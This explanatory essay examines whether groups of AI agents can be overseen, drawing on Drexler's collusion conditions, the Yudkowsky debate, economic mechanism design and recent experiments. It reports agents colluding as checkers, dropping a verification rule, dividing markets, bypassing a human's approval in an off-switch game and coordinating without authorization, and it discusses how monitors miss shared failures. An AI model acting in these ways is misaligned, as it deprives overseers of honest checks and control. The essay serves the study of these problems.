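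The formula applies to averages, and a majority vote can be much more accurate than it suggests. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise decide independently. Suppose a thousand agents are each right 60 percent of the time, and all give the same copied answer on one question in ten. Their correlation is 0.1, so by the formula they are equivalent to about ten independent agents, whose majority would be right about 73 percent of the time. But the majority of the thousand is almost never wrong when they decide independently, so it is right about 96 percent of the time, and on the other 4 percent of questions all thousand give the same wrong answer.

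A high correlation also doesn't show that agents intend to cooperate. The insurers' instances could make nearly identical errors about floods while competing hard for customers. Agents with uncorrelated errors can still agree to fix prices, just as sellers running different models sometimes kept prices high together.

### The same mistake everywhere at once

Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would do many different things. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game together, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more,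 because they will have different histories and run on different models, but still much less than people do.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this makes some kinds of bad behaviour more dangerous than developers assume. Many accounts of AI risk describe a model that secretly pursues the same goal wherever it runs. Anderson also worries about models that behave well almost everywhere but badly in particular situations. If thousands of instances work in the same codebase and something in it triggers the bad behaviour, it could affect all of them at once. Bad behaviour could also spread as agents read one another's messages. Showing that a model has no consistent hidden goal wouldn't rule out either possibility.

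OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that a group of its agents had coordinated without authorization. Anderson takes this as a sign that when one instance goes wrong, others are likely to follow. He still considers such failures less dangerous than deliberate, coordinated scheming, and cites research that found it is currently easy to limit the spread of bad behaviour between agents.

Anderson recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. This should help, but small models from different makers still had a correlation of 0.40, so the monitor will probably miss some of the same things as the agent.

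## Using AI systems to check one another

A developer that monitors its agents with a different model relies on that model to report what it finds. A monitor that isn't fully trusted either might cover for the agents. Drexler thinks people could still get trustworthy answers from a group of such systems, even if each is far more capable than its overseers and untrustworthy by itself.

A city might ask several AI systems to design a bridge and several others to look for faults in the designs, then have an engineer pick one. The city, as the principal, faces the strategic difficulty, because it wants a sound bridge but can't judge the designs unaided. If a design system hides a weakness, the weakness stays hidden only if every critic that notices it keeps quiet, which Drexler argues is hard to arrange.

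### Six conditions for collusion

The argument comes from section 20 of Drexler's 2019 report, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints in adapted form. It assumes developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level and can control what information those systems receive. It allows that any of the systems might try to deceive people. Drexler lists six conditions that help agents collude and six opposite conditions that hinder them. He argues that designers would mostly choose the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, because they produce better answers.

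| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Why a designer would want it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Several competing proposals give better answers |
| Works even if some agents defect | Fails unless every agent joins | Any one of several critics can point out a bad answer |
| Similar agents | Diverse agents, some with opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
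| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly can't see | A fixed model that starts fresh on each problem gives stable results |
| Everyone knows the situation | Agents lack shared knowledge of it | Each system learns mainly what its own task requires |

If this is right, preventing collusion requires little loss of performance. Drexler firmly claims this for the first five conditions. The sixth looks the hardest to meet, because developers train most leading models on much of the same text.

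The first condition depends heavily on the second. If the city rejects a design as soon as one critic proves a fault, the conspirators have to win over every critic added. Under majority vote, the design passes even if nine of twenty critics object. More agents may not help when they are copies, since *More than Independent* found that copies colluded more in larger groups.

Drexler argues against the claim that superintelligent systems would collude under any arrangement. A single arrangement that prevents collusion is enough to refute that claim, and he points out that examples of failed arrangements don't rescue it. But the city has to pick a particular arrangement, and it could pick one that fails even if another would work.

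### One principal with many agents

Economists have worked out in some detail what a principal gains from having several agents. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains when comparing the agents' results helps. Suppose two AI systems each search a batch of code for bugs, and their owner wants to reward effort. The number of bugs each finds depends on its effort, how buggy that week's code is, and its own luck. Say the code adds a variance of 9 to each count and luck adds 1.

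If the owner rewards each system for its own count, the noise in the reward has a variance of 10. If the owner rewards the difference between the two counts, the state of the code cancels out and the variance falls to 2. Competition helps the owner here only because changes in the state of the code affect both counts. If the code were equally buggy every week, taking the difference would raise the variance from 1 to 2.

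A principal can also use one agent's private information to check another's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) that a seller can do this when bidders' valuations are correlated. The same idea works for critics. Suppose half of all bridge designs are sound, and each of two critics judges a design correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Their private findings agree 82 percent of the time. The city pays each critic $18 if their reports match and charges each $82 if they differ.

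If the other critic is honest, a critic that reports honestly breaks even on average, because 0.82 × $18 equals 0.18 × $82. A critic that reports the opposite of what it found loses $64 on average. So the city pays nothing, on average, for honest reports, and anyone who wants to buy a false one must pay at least $64.

Both schemes fail if the systems collude. If both critics say every design is sound, their reports match and the city pays each of them $18 every time. If both bug-hunting systems search half as hard, the difference between their counts stays the same.

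Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) studied an inspector who can hide evidence in return for a payment from the worker being inspected. Similarly, suppose a city uses one AI system to produce a design and another to critique it. If keeping a weakness hidden is worth $100 to the design system, the city must offer the critic about $100 to expose it, or less if side payments are costly to make.

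Adding critics can lower the reward needed to keep each one honest. If the design system has to buy silence but can't tell which of twenty critics have found the weakness, it has to pay all of them. A reward of just over $5 per critic is then enough to make buying their silence unprofitable. If the critics can tell the design system what they found, it only has to pay those that found something. This supports Drexler's case for limiting communication.

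Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) models agents who can make side deals but still hide some information from each other. Collusion generally prevents the principal from extracting everything that Crémer and McLean's scheme would otherwise yield. The principal isn't helpless, though, because the agents also have trouble bargaining with partners whose information they can't see.

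All of these schemes require the principal to give agents something they want. A developer can reward an AI system during training, but the system may end up with other goals. If the city doesn't know what a critic wants, it can't know what reward the critic would prefer to the offer to keep quiet.

### Twenty checkers and one shared failure

Suppose a design has a serious fault, and each of twenty checkers has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If the checkers are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent, so twenty mediocre checkers would be a fairly good safeguard.

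Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases something silences all twenty at once. It could be a type of fault that none of their training covered, or a shared decision to say nothing. The chance that the fault gets through is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8²⁰,

which is about 11 percent.

| Checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
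| 10 | 11% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 10% |

With the common cause of failure, increasing the number of checkers from twenty to a hundred barely lowers the failure rate. Halving the probability of the common cause to 5 percent would cut the failure rate with twenty checkers to about 6 percent, lower than any number of extra checkers could bring it.

Testing the checkers one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each would catch 18 percent of faults instead of 20, while the share that gets past all of them is nearly ten times as high. The city could instead plant a thousand faults and count how many get past all the checkers. It should expect about 12 if the checkers are independent and about 110 if they share the common cause. The test would be of little use if the checkers can tell planted faults from real ones, as the mechanic could with the council's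 white cars.

Letting a single checker block a design also leads to false alarms. If each of the twenty checkers wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound designs, a third of sound designs will receive at least one objection. Requiring two objections cuts that share to 6 percent, but raises the chance of missing a real fault from 1.2 to about 7 percent, even when the checkers are independent. Drexler's second condition is therefore much more practical when a checker can prove its objection, for instance with a calculation that an engineer can repeat.

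### Would smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Yudkowsky objected to Drexler's argument in a 2022 online discussion. He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that people could keep twenty systems much smarter than themselves from cooperating if all twenty would do better by it. The systems might find a strategy no human had thought of. They might also use a simple one, in which each considers what kinds of system the others could be and cooperates if enough of those kinds would probably cooperate too.

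Yudkowsky thinks humans couldn't join such a bargain. If they understood the systems well enough to join, they could negotiate safely with a single AI and wouldn't need twenty.

Drexler replied that this was no reason to reject his proposal. He thought that dismissing a whole family of promising designs would take something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. He also objected to picturing every capable system as a mind with plans of its own, since a language model, for example, can imitate many different agents without pursuing their goals. He did accept that overseers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

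Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate. He asked how anyone could use them to prevent a disaster when someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong defences before the stronger systems existed.

Yudkowsky also thought a group of checkers would be more dangerous than one narrow system in at least one respect, because the checkers would have to be good at thinking about minds and deception to catch each other's deceptions. He preferred a single system that works only on an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all.

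Some invented payoffs help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose each of the twenty critics gains 10 if they all stay silent about a fault, 3 if it exposes the fault, and nothing if it stays silent while another critic speaks. It is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to stay silent, and also for all of them to expose the fault. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If a critic thinks each of the other nineteen will independently stay silent with probability *q*, its expected gain from silence is 10*q*¹⁹, which is more than 3 only if *q* is above about 0.94.

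When critics decide independently, small doubts about each of them add up. If a critic is 95 percent sure that each of nineteen others will stay silent, the chance that all of them do is only 38 percent. But if all the critics reason in the same way, they will all speak or all stay silent, so a critic that is 95 percent sure of one can be nearly as sure of the rest. Drexler's argument requires their decisions to be largely independent. Yudkowsky expects very capable reasoners to reach the same answer, and neither of them has proved his case.

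Whether critics collude also depends on how much they gain from it compared with exposing an error. If the city raises the reward for exposure from 3 to 9, each critic has to be over 99 percent sure that every other critic will stay silent before silence is the better choice. With a reward above 10, exposure is better whatever the others do. Yudkowsky has in mind systems that could gain control of the future by colluding, and no city could offer a reward larger than that. Drexler's argument is more convincing for limited tasks such as checking a bridge, where a critic gains little by colluding.

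### Checkers that stopped following a rule

Experiments with current models can test whether Drexler's conditions hinder collusion in practice, though they can't settle what superintelligent systems would do. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents each examine a piece of code for bugs and then accept or reject the other's finding. A rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and a message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject every time.

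The agents also earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the actual quality of the other's work. Most of the work was good, so accepting it earned more points than following the rule. Pairs that never received a reward never accepted each other's work. Pairs with the reward often began accepting summaries instead of logs. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted. For each of three models, Cahyono saved fifteen histories at the point where two rounds had been collusive, then reran each history with one thing changed.

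The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
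| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents mostly kept accepting the other agent's work after the reward for accepting had gone. The penalty is a weak test because it only just outweighed what they earned by accepting. If 95 percent of the other agent's work is good, an agent facing the penalty loses half a point on average by accepting and gains half a point by rejecting. A heavier penalty might have worked better.

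Calling this collusion slightly overstates it. After Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the other still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model, although the newcomer never accepted anything in return. The agent had learned from experience that a summary was good enough, and wasn't repaying a favour. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, agents from these pairs accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they could still catch faults when they had the evidence and weren't covering for each other. Whether or not the agents collude, an overseer who depends on the rule has no check if both stop applying it.

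The results most strongly support Drexler's fifth condition, that agents should start fresh on each problem. Wiping both memories ended the behaviour in every history, while wiping part of the memory usually didn't. A single wipe isn't enough while the reward continues, as all fifteen DeepSeek pairs with two new agents were accepting each other's work again within five rounds. The agents would have to start fresh every time, which is a drawback for any task that requires learning from experience.

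The second condition also worked well. Once the reward had stopped, one new agent that kept to the rule was enough to prevent joint acceptance in every run. Diversity helped less. Cahyono also tried newcomers from a different company's model while the reward continued, and joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The experiment used only pairs of agents, though, so it doesn't test Drexler's first condition, and Cahyono chose histories in which the behaviour had formed fairly quickly. Changing the rule so that agents could follow it was the most effective remedy.

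### Agents with a private channel

Drexler's fourth condition limits who can talk to whom. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two members of a team get a private channel. In one setting, software agents with different skills and hours divide up a list of tasks. The researchers gave the channel to two agents chosen at random, without suggesting that they use it against the others.

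A language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues also measured the pair's advantage, which is high if both agents got close to the best tasks available to them while the others didn't. Across nineteen models, the private channel raised the message score by 0.51 on average. It raised the advantage by 0.31, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so it had no reliable effect on what the agents did.

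Nakamura and colleagues describe most of the models as having a propensity to collude, which is more than these figures support. Eleven of the nineteen models had a higher advantage with the channel, but about half would by chance. The message score is also hard to interpret. In one private message that could be ordinary teamwork, an agent claims a poster task, suggests jobs that would suit its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. The best evidence of an effect on actions comes from fifty paired runs of GPT-4.1 mini, in which the advantage rose by 2.18, but the researchers had picked that model because it scored high in the first test.

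When the researchers told pairs of agents to collude in a simulated hospital network, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. Drexler's list includes the number of agents but not what each one controls. Even a group of twenty agents offers little protection if one of them controls a resource the others depend on.

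An AI monitor read the private channel and posted any sign of a coalition where the whole team could see it. Over forty paired runs, this cut the advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42, even though the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. A checker may not need to be a different model, then, if it has a different job and nothing to gain from colluding. Most of the teams used a single model, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether a mix of models would have helped further.

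Limiting communication makes it harder for colluders to find each other, but it can also prevent honest agents from checking claims with one another. In another test, hostile agents spread false claims about when others could attend meetings. The claims often failed to spread in networks where every agent could reach every other in one or two steps, because honest agents could compare what they had heard. Giving every agent a reliable record to consult avoids this trade-off, at least for simple facts. In a separate test, such a record reduced the number of agents that believed a false claim from eight in forty to none.

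### Fines for colluding sellers

An overseer can watch for collusion and punish it, instead of designing a group so that its members can't collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of oversight on pairs of AI sellers in a repeated Cournot market with two goods. The sellers could collude by dividing the market, so that each sold mainly one good and faced little competition in it.

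The experiment compared three sets of rules, with ninety runs of each. In the first, nothing restrained the sellers. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public sales figures for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Sellers could also earn back good standing.

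Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules, 44 percent with the written ban and 5.6 percent with enforcement. The ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers divided the market more under the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, three of which paired models from different companies.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with the same kind of calculation as the one for the mechanic who pads bills. If collusion adds *G* to a seller's profit each round, the seller has no reason to collude when

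*pS* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the program detects it and *S* is the expected loss from the sanctions. The condition doesn't require the sellers to care about the rules, only about profit.

However, the sellers don't seem to have made this calculation in advance. The program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. A seller that had worked out that collusion was unprofitable would rarely have been fined. It seems more likely that the sellers changed course after being caught. The program also told every seller each round what it was monitoring and how to recover from a penalty. This advice may partly explain the change, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the fines.

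The program looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the sellers may partly have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to collude less. The 16 percent fall in total profit is encouraging, but some of it came from the fines. The prices buyers paid would be a better test of whether collusion fell. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming, and that a market with two sellers is a narrow test.

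### Layers that have to fail separately

A market with many kinds of agent would need more than one rule. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, at Google DeepMind, consider a future in which no single AI system has general intelligence but a network of specialized agents does. They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection:

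1. The market's own rules limit the agents' access to the outside world, tie each agent to a legal owner and charge agents for harm to others.
2. Each agent has to meet safety standards before it can enter.
3. People and automated systems monitor the market for collusion and for sudden jumps in what the agents can do together.
4. Laws, insurance and international agreements hold the owners responsible.

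Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align a mind they can't see into. For high-stakes tasks, they suggest that an agent put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The deposit serves as *S* in the condition for deterrence, and *p* depends on the overseer. If the overseer might side with the agent, the market again has Tirole's problem of paying an inspector enough to stay honest.

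They expect the combined layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of four layers misses 20 percent of dangerous events. If the layers fail independently, only 0.16 percent of events get past all four. If a common cause disables all four in 5 percent of cases and they otherwise fail independently, about 5.2 percent get through, roughly thirty times as many.

Several of the proposed safeguards could fail for the same reason. An AI judge would decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, AI systems would help to monitor transactions, and other AI systems would test the market for weaknesses. If they all run on similar models, one kind of error could affect most of the safeguards. Many of these safeguards don't yet exist in a working form, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody has measured how often they would fail together.

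The market's central infrastructure is another possible common cause of failure. Somebody has to run the register of identities, the transaction logs and the emergency stops. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They recommend several independent overseers with the power to intervene. Having several overseers will help less if they all use the same AI model to read the logs.

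## Whether a crowd of agents is easier to predict than one

An overseer who sets fines or chooses safeguards for a market has to estimate how often something will go wrong. This seems easier when there are many agents. An insurer can predict fairly well how many houses will burn down next year, even though it can't predict which ones.

### Totals and single events

Suppose each of 10,000 shopping agents has a 30 percent chance of ordering a certain battery on a given day, and they all decide independently. An observer who bets that a particular agent won't order will lose 30 percent of the time. The total is much easier to predict. It averages 3,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46, so on 19 days out of 20 it will be within about 3 percent of 3,000. This is an example of the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent choices gets closer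 to its expected value as their number grows.

Correlation between the agents' choices would remove most of this predictability, as it did with the estimates of flood losses. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 1,450.

Events that are rare for one agent also become regular across many. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of leaking its owner's bank details, a single agent will take about 27 years, on average, to do so. Ten thousand such agents will leak about 365 times a year. An insurer can easily set a premium for that without knowing whose details will leak. But if the event were the release of a dangerous virus, a steady average would not be reassuring, because even one release would be a disaster.

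### Markets of random bidders

A market's rules can also make it predictable, however its traders make decisions. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The trades still produced close to 100 percent of the possible gains.

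For example, suppose one buyer values a battery at 100, and a seller can supply it for 20. The buyer bids at random between 0 and 100, and the seller asks at random between 20 and 100. The bid is at least as high as the ask on 40 percent of tries, so the chance that they haven't traded after ten tries is only 0.6 percent. A second buyer, who values the battery at 30, would succeed on only about 2 percent of tries. The battery therefore almost always goes to the buyer who values it more, though none of the traders is aiming for that result.

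An observer can predict the total gain of 80 but not who will get it, since the price could be anything from 20 to 100. Critics have pointed out that prices in the original simulations didn't really converge either, and that the ban on losses restricts the traders and isn't part of the market's rules. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) adds that traders would need more cognitive skill without some of the model's simplifying assumptions.

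The example is predictable because traders can only name a price, much as Cournot's sellers can only choose a quantity. It has just three traders, so its predictability doesn't come from a crowd.

### When an equilibrium is too hard to find

Game theorists usually predict what strategic agents will do by finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding one for Cournot's sellers took a few lines of algebra. In 1951 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no quick way to find one.

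In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2005), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* in games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon showed that two players are enough. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, and finding it is like following a path through a maze too large to draw, in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. If you start at a dead end, your path can't loop back on itself, so it must eventually reach another dead end, which is the solution. But the path may be too long for any computer to follow.

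"Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class, so a fast method for finding Nash equilibria would also solve every other PPAD problem quickly. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists doubt that one does. Using prices doesn't avoid this difficulty in general, because the class also includes the problem of finding market equilibria, as Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*.

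Letting the agents find the equilibrium themselves doesn't avoid the calculation, because their adjustments to one another are also a computation. If agents always reached an equilibrium quickly, anyone could find equilibria quickly by simulating them. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore take their result as evidence that agents in some games would need a prohibitively long time to converge. More capable agents would face the same limit. In those games, an observer who assumed the agents were already in equilibrium would mispredict their behavior.

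However, this result is about the hardest games. The fishing game is easy to solve, and nobody knows how much of an economy of AI agents would be hard in this sense.

Players may not reach a Nash equilibrium even with unlimited time, although defenders of the equilibrium approach often say that "the players will eventually get there". *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games no process of adjustment is guaranteed to end at a Nash equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), that proof uses a demanding definition of convergence and a rather special game in which two players each have three actions. The later paper uses complexity theory to extend the result to more ordinary games and weaker definitions of convergence.

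Extra players can also make convergence easier. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games with far more players than actions per player. In nearly all of these games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, a simple adjustment rule leads to one. This helps in predicting a crowd of agents with a few options each, though the observer may still not know which equilibrium they will reach, since there can be many.

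### Learning that never settles

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied what happens when players learn from experience in games too complicated to solve. They generated two-player games with fifty moves for each player and random payoffs. Each player kept a score for every move and updated it after each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the move would have earned.

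The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × score). A high α means the player forgets quickly, and a high β means a small difference in score has a large effect on the choice. Economists have found that such rules roughly match how people learn in simple laboratory games.

Play tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, it usually didn't. The players' strategies often became *chaotic*, meaning a tiny difference at the start would grow until it ruined any forecast. Players could use a move often for a while and then almost never for a long time.

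The players' combined payoff was also hard to predict. It stayed fairly steady for long periods and then swung wildly, much as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer argue that no reasonable amount of past data would help when chaos involves so many moves at once, and they conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to *p* players. They calculated that when payoffs are unrelated, play settles only if

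α/β > √(*e*(*p* − 1)),

where *e* is about 2.72. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. A hundred players would therefore have to forget ten times as fast as two, or react a tenth as strongly to their scores, before their play settled. The unstable range also grows with the number of players when their interests conflict. When their interests coincide, play with long memories does settle, but on one of several outcomes.

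Sanders and colleagues could simulate games with at most five players, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs. Their results for larger groups come from an approximation that assumes a very large number of moves.

The random payoffs matter more. In a random game, a player's payoff depends on exactly what each of the others did, whereas a seller in a large market only needs to know the price. This kind of chaos is therefore a greater worry with a hundred agents in a supply chain, each waiting for parts from particular others, than with a hundred thousand agents booking hotel rooms.

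### A town where wages stayed the same

Simulated economies of language models give some idea of how AI agents behave in practice. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun simulated a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents (*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, 2026). The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. Regmi and colleagues compared runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many, each lasting two simulated weeks.

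| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a new price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

In a human town, busy owners would probably raise their prices and pay more to attract staff. Here, wages barely changed, even as they fell from 90 to 20 percent of revenue. The agents also spent little. Twenty agents chosen at random received a gift of 5,000 rupees, and they still held about 97 percent of it at the end of the run. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall, though often over more than two weeks.

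Some of this comes from the design. Every menu started with prices already on it, and agents used the tool for changing them only about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they could raise wages might have changed the result, but they didn't test this.

The town was regular enough that an observer who had watched several runs could have predicted a good deal about the next one. Inequality, for example, ended up almost the same with few tourists as with many. But an economist who expected the town to respond like a human one would have been wrong about both wages and prices. Past runs would also have been a poor guide after a change of model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23 percent, and every other outcome they measured changed too. Removing the agents' memory had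 no detectable effect on the economy, but they tested this with only six matched pairs of runs.

This is evidence against the view that economics is enough without a theory of what goes on inside the machines. It isn't decisive, because a town of 100 agents is not a large competitive market. Language-model economies can also behave more conventionally. In *SimCity* (2025), a one-off shock moved the price of a good such as electricity, and the price gradually returned to its long-run level.

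Two weeks was also too short to judge how the town would develop. At that point the agents' ranking by wealth correlated at 0.96 with their ranking at the start, so the distribution looked fixed. The correlation was 0.83 after twelve weeks, and 0.75 in the one run that lasted twenty-six.

### Traders who knew each other's limits

How much information agents have can also change what they do. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran double auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all instances of one model. Each submitted a single price for one unit. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, stopping at the first pair whose bid was below the ask.

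In one version, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, each agent knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
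| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The extra information led sellers to ask for more above their costs with all ten models tested, and buyers to bid further below their values with nine of them. Suppose the buyer values a battery at 100 and the seller can supply it for 20. If each knows the other's limit and tries to keep three quarters of the gain, the seller asks 80, the buyer bids 40, and they don't trade. Any price from 20 to 100 could be an equilibrium, so neither can predict what the other will name, even when both know all the figures.

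Gode and Sunder's random bidders came closer to full efficiency than Opus 5.5 did with exact figures, but the comparison is unfair because the random bidders could keep trying. With only one try, the random buyer and seller in the earlier example would trade 40 percent of the time.

The effect of information also depended on the task. When two agents bartered two kinds of goods, exact figures lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. With ten kinds of goods, exact figures helped nine of the ten models. An observer would therefore need to know both the model and the task to predict whether more information would help. Six traders are too few to count as a crowd, and Erdogan and colleagues didn't measure how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again. But an overseer who publishes traders' private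 figures to make a market easier to follow may well change how the traders behave.

### Tests of one agent and tests of a group

Agents that each pass a test alone may still behave badly as a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows how this can happen with *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

In one model, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the human can stop a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to act without waiting.

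In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40 to 60. When the other agent is off, each expects 0.49 from waiting for the manager and 0.48 from acting, so it waits and would pass a test by itself. The table shows what they expect when both are on, with agent 1's figure first. (Switching off is worse for both.)

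| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching its own campaign, whatever agent 2 does. If it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2's best response is to act too, so both agents bypass the manager, though neither would have done so alone.

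These agents only just passed the individual test, which an agent fails if it expects its campaign to earn more than 0.5. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, agent 1 would still wait after agent 2 had launched if it expected its own campaign to earn at most 0.2 and the other's to lose as much as its own earned. A stricter individual test could therefore have caught the problem, but the tester would have to know how the campaigns interact in order to set the right limit. If the profit from running both campaigns were the sum of their separate profits, agents that wait alone would also wait together, however many there were.

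An earlier version of the paper has an example in which two countries' cyber-defence agents do best if both wait for approval. Both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria, so an observer who knows the payoffs still can't tell which will happen.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single language-model agents with teams of the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were proposals from a simulated consultancy, based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. An AI grader scored each proposal from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude to judge ethics. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work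 less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Single agents refused more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in ethics. The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was part of the cause. An agent that only had to make a financial projection didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents raised concerns, which the others ignored and left out of later emails. In a software task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though its own program was more balanced.

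With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and in a task about treating hospital patients with sepsis. In the third setting, a news recommendation system, single agents and teams both improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. GPT models showed no general gap. So a team isn't always less ethical than its members, but a single agent's behavior didn't reliably predict how a team would behave.

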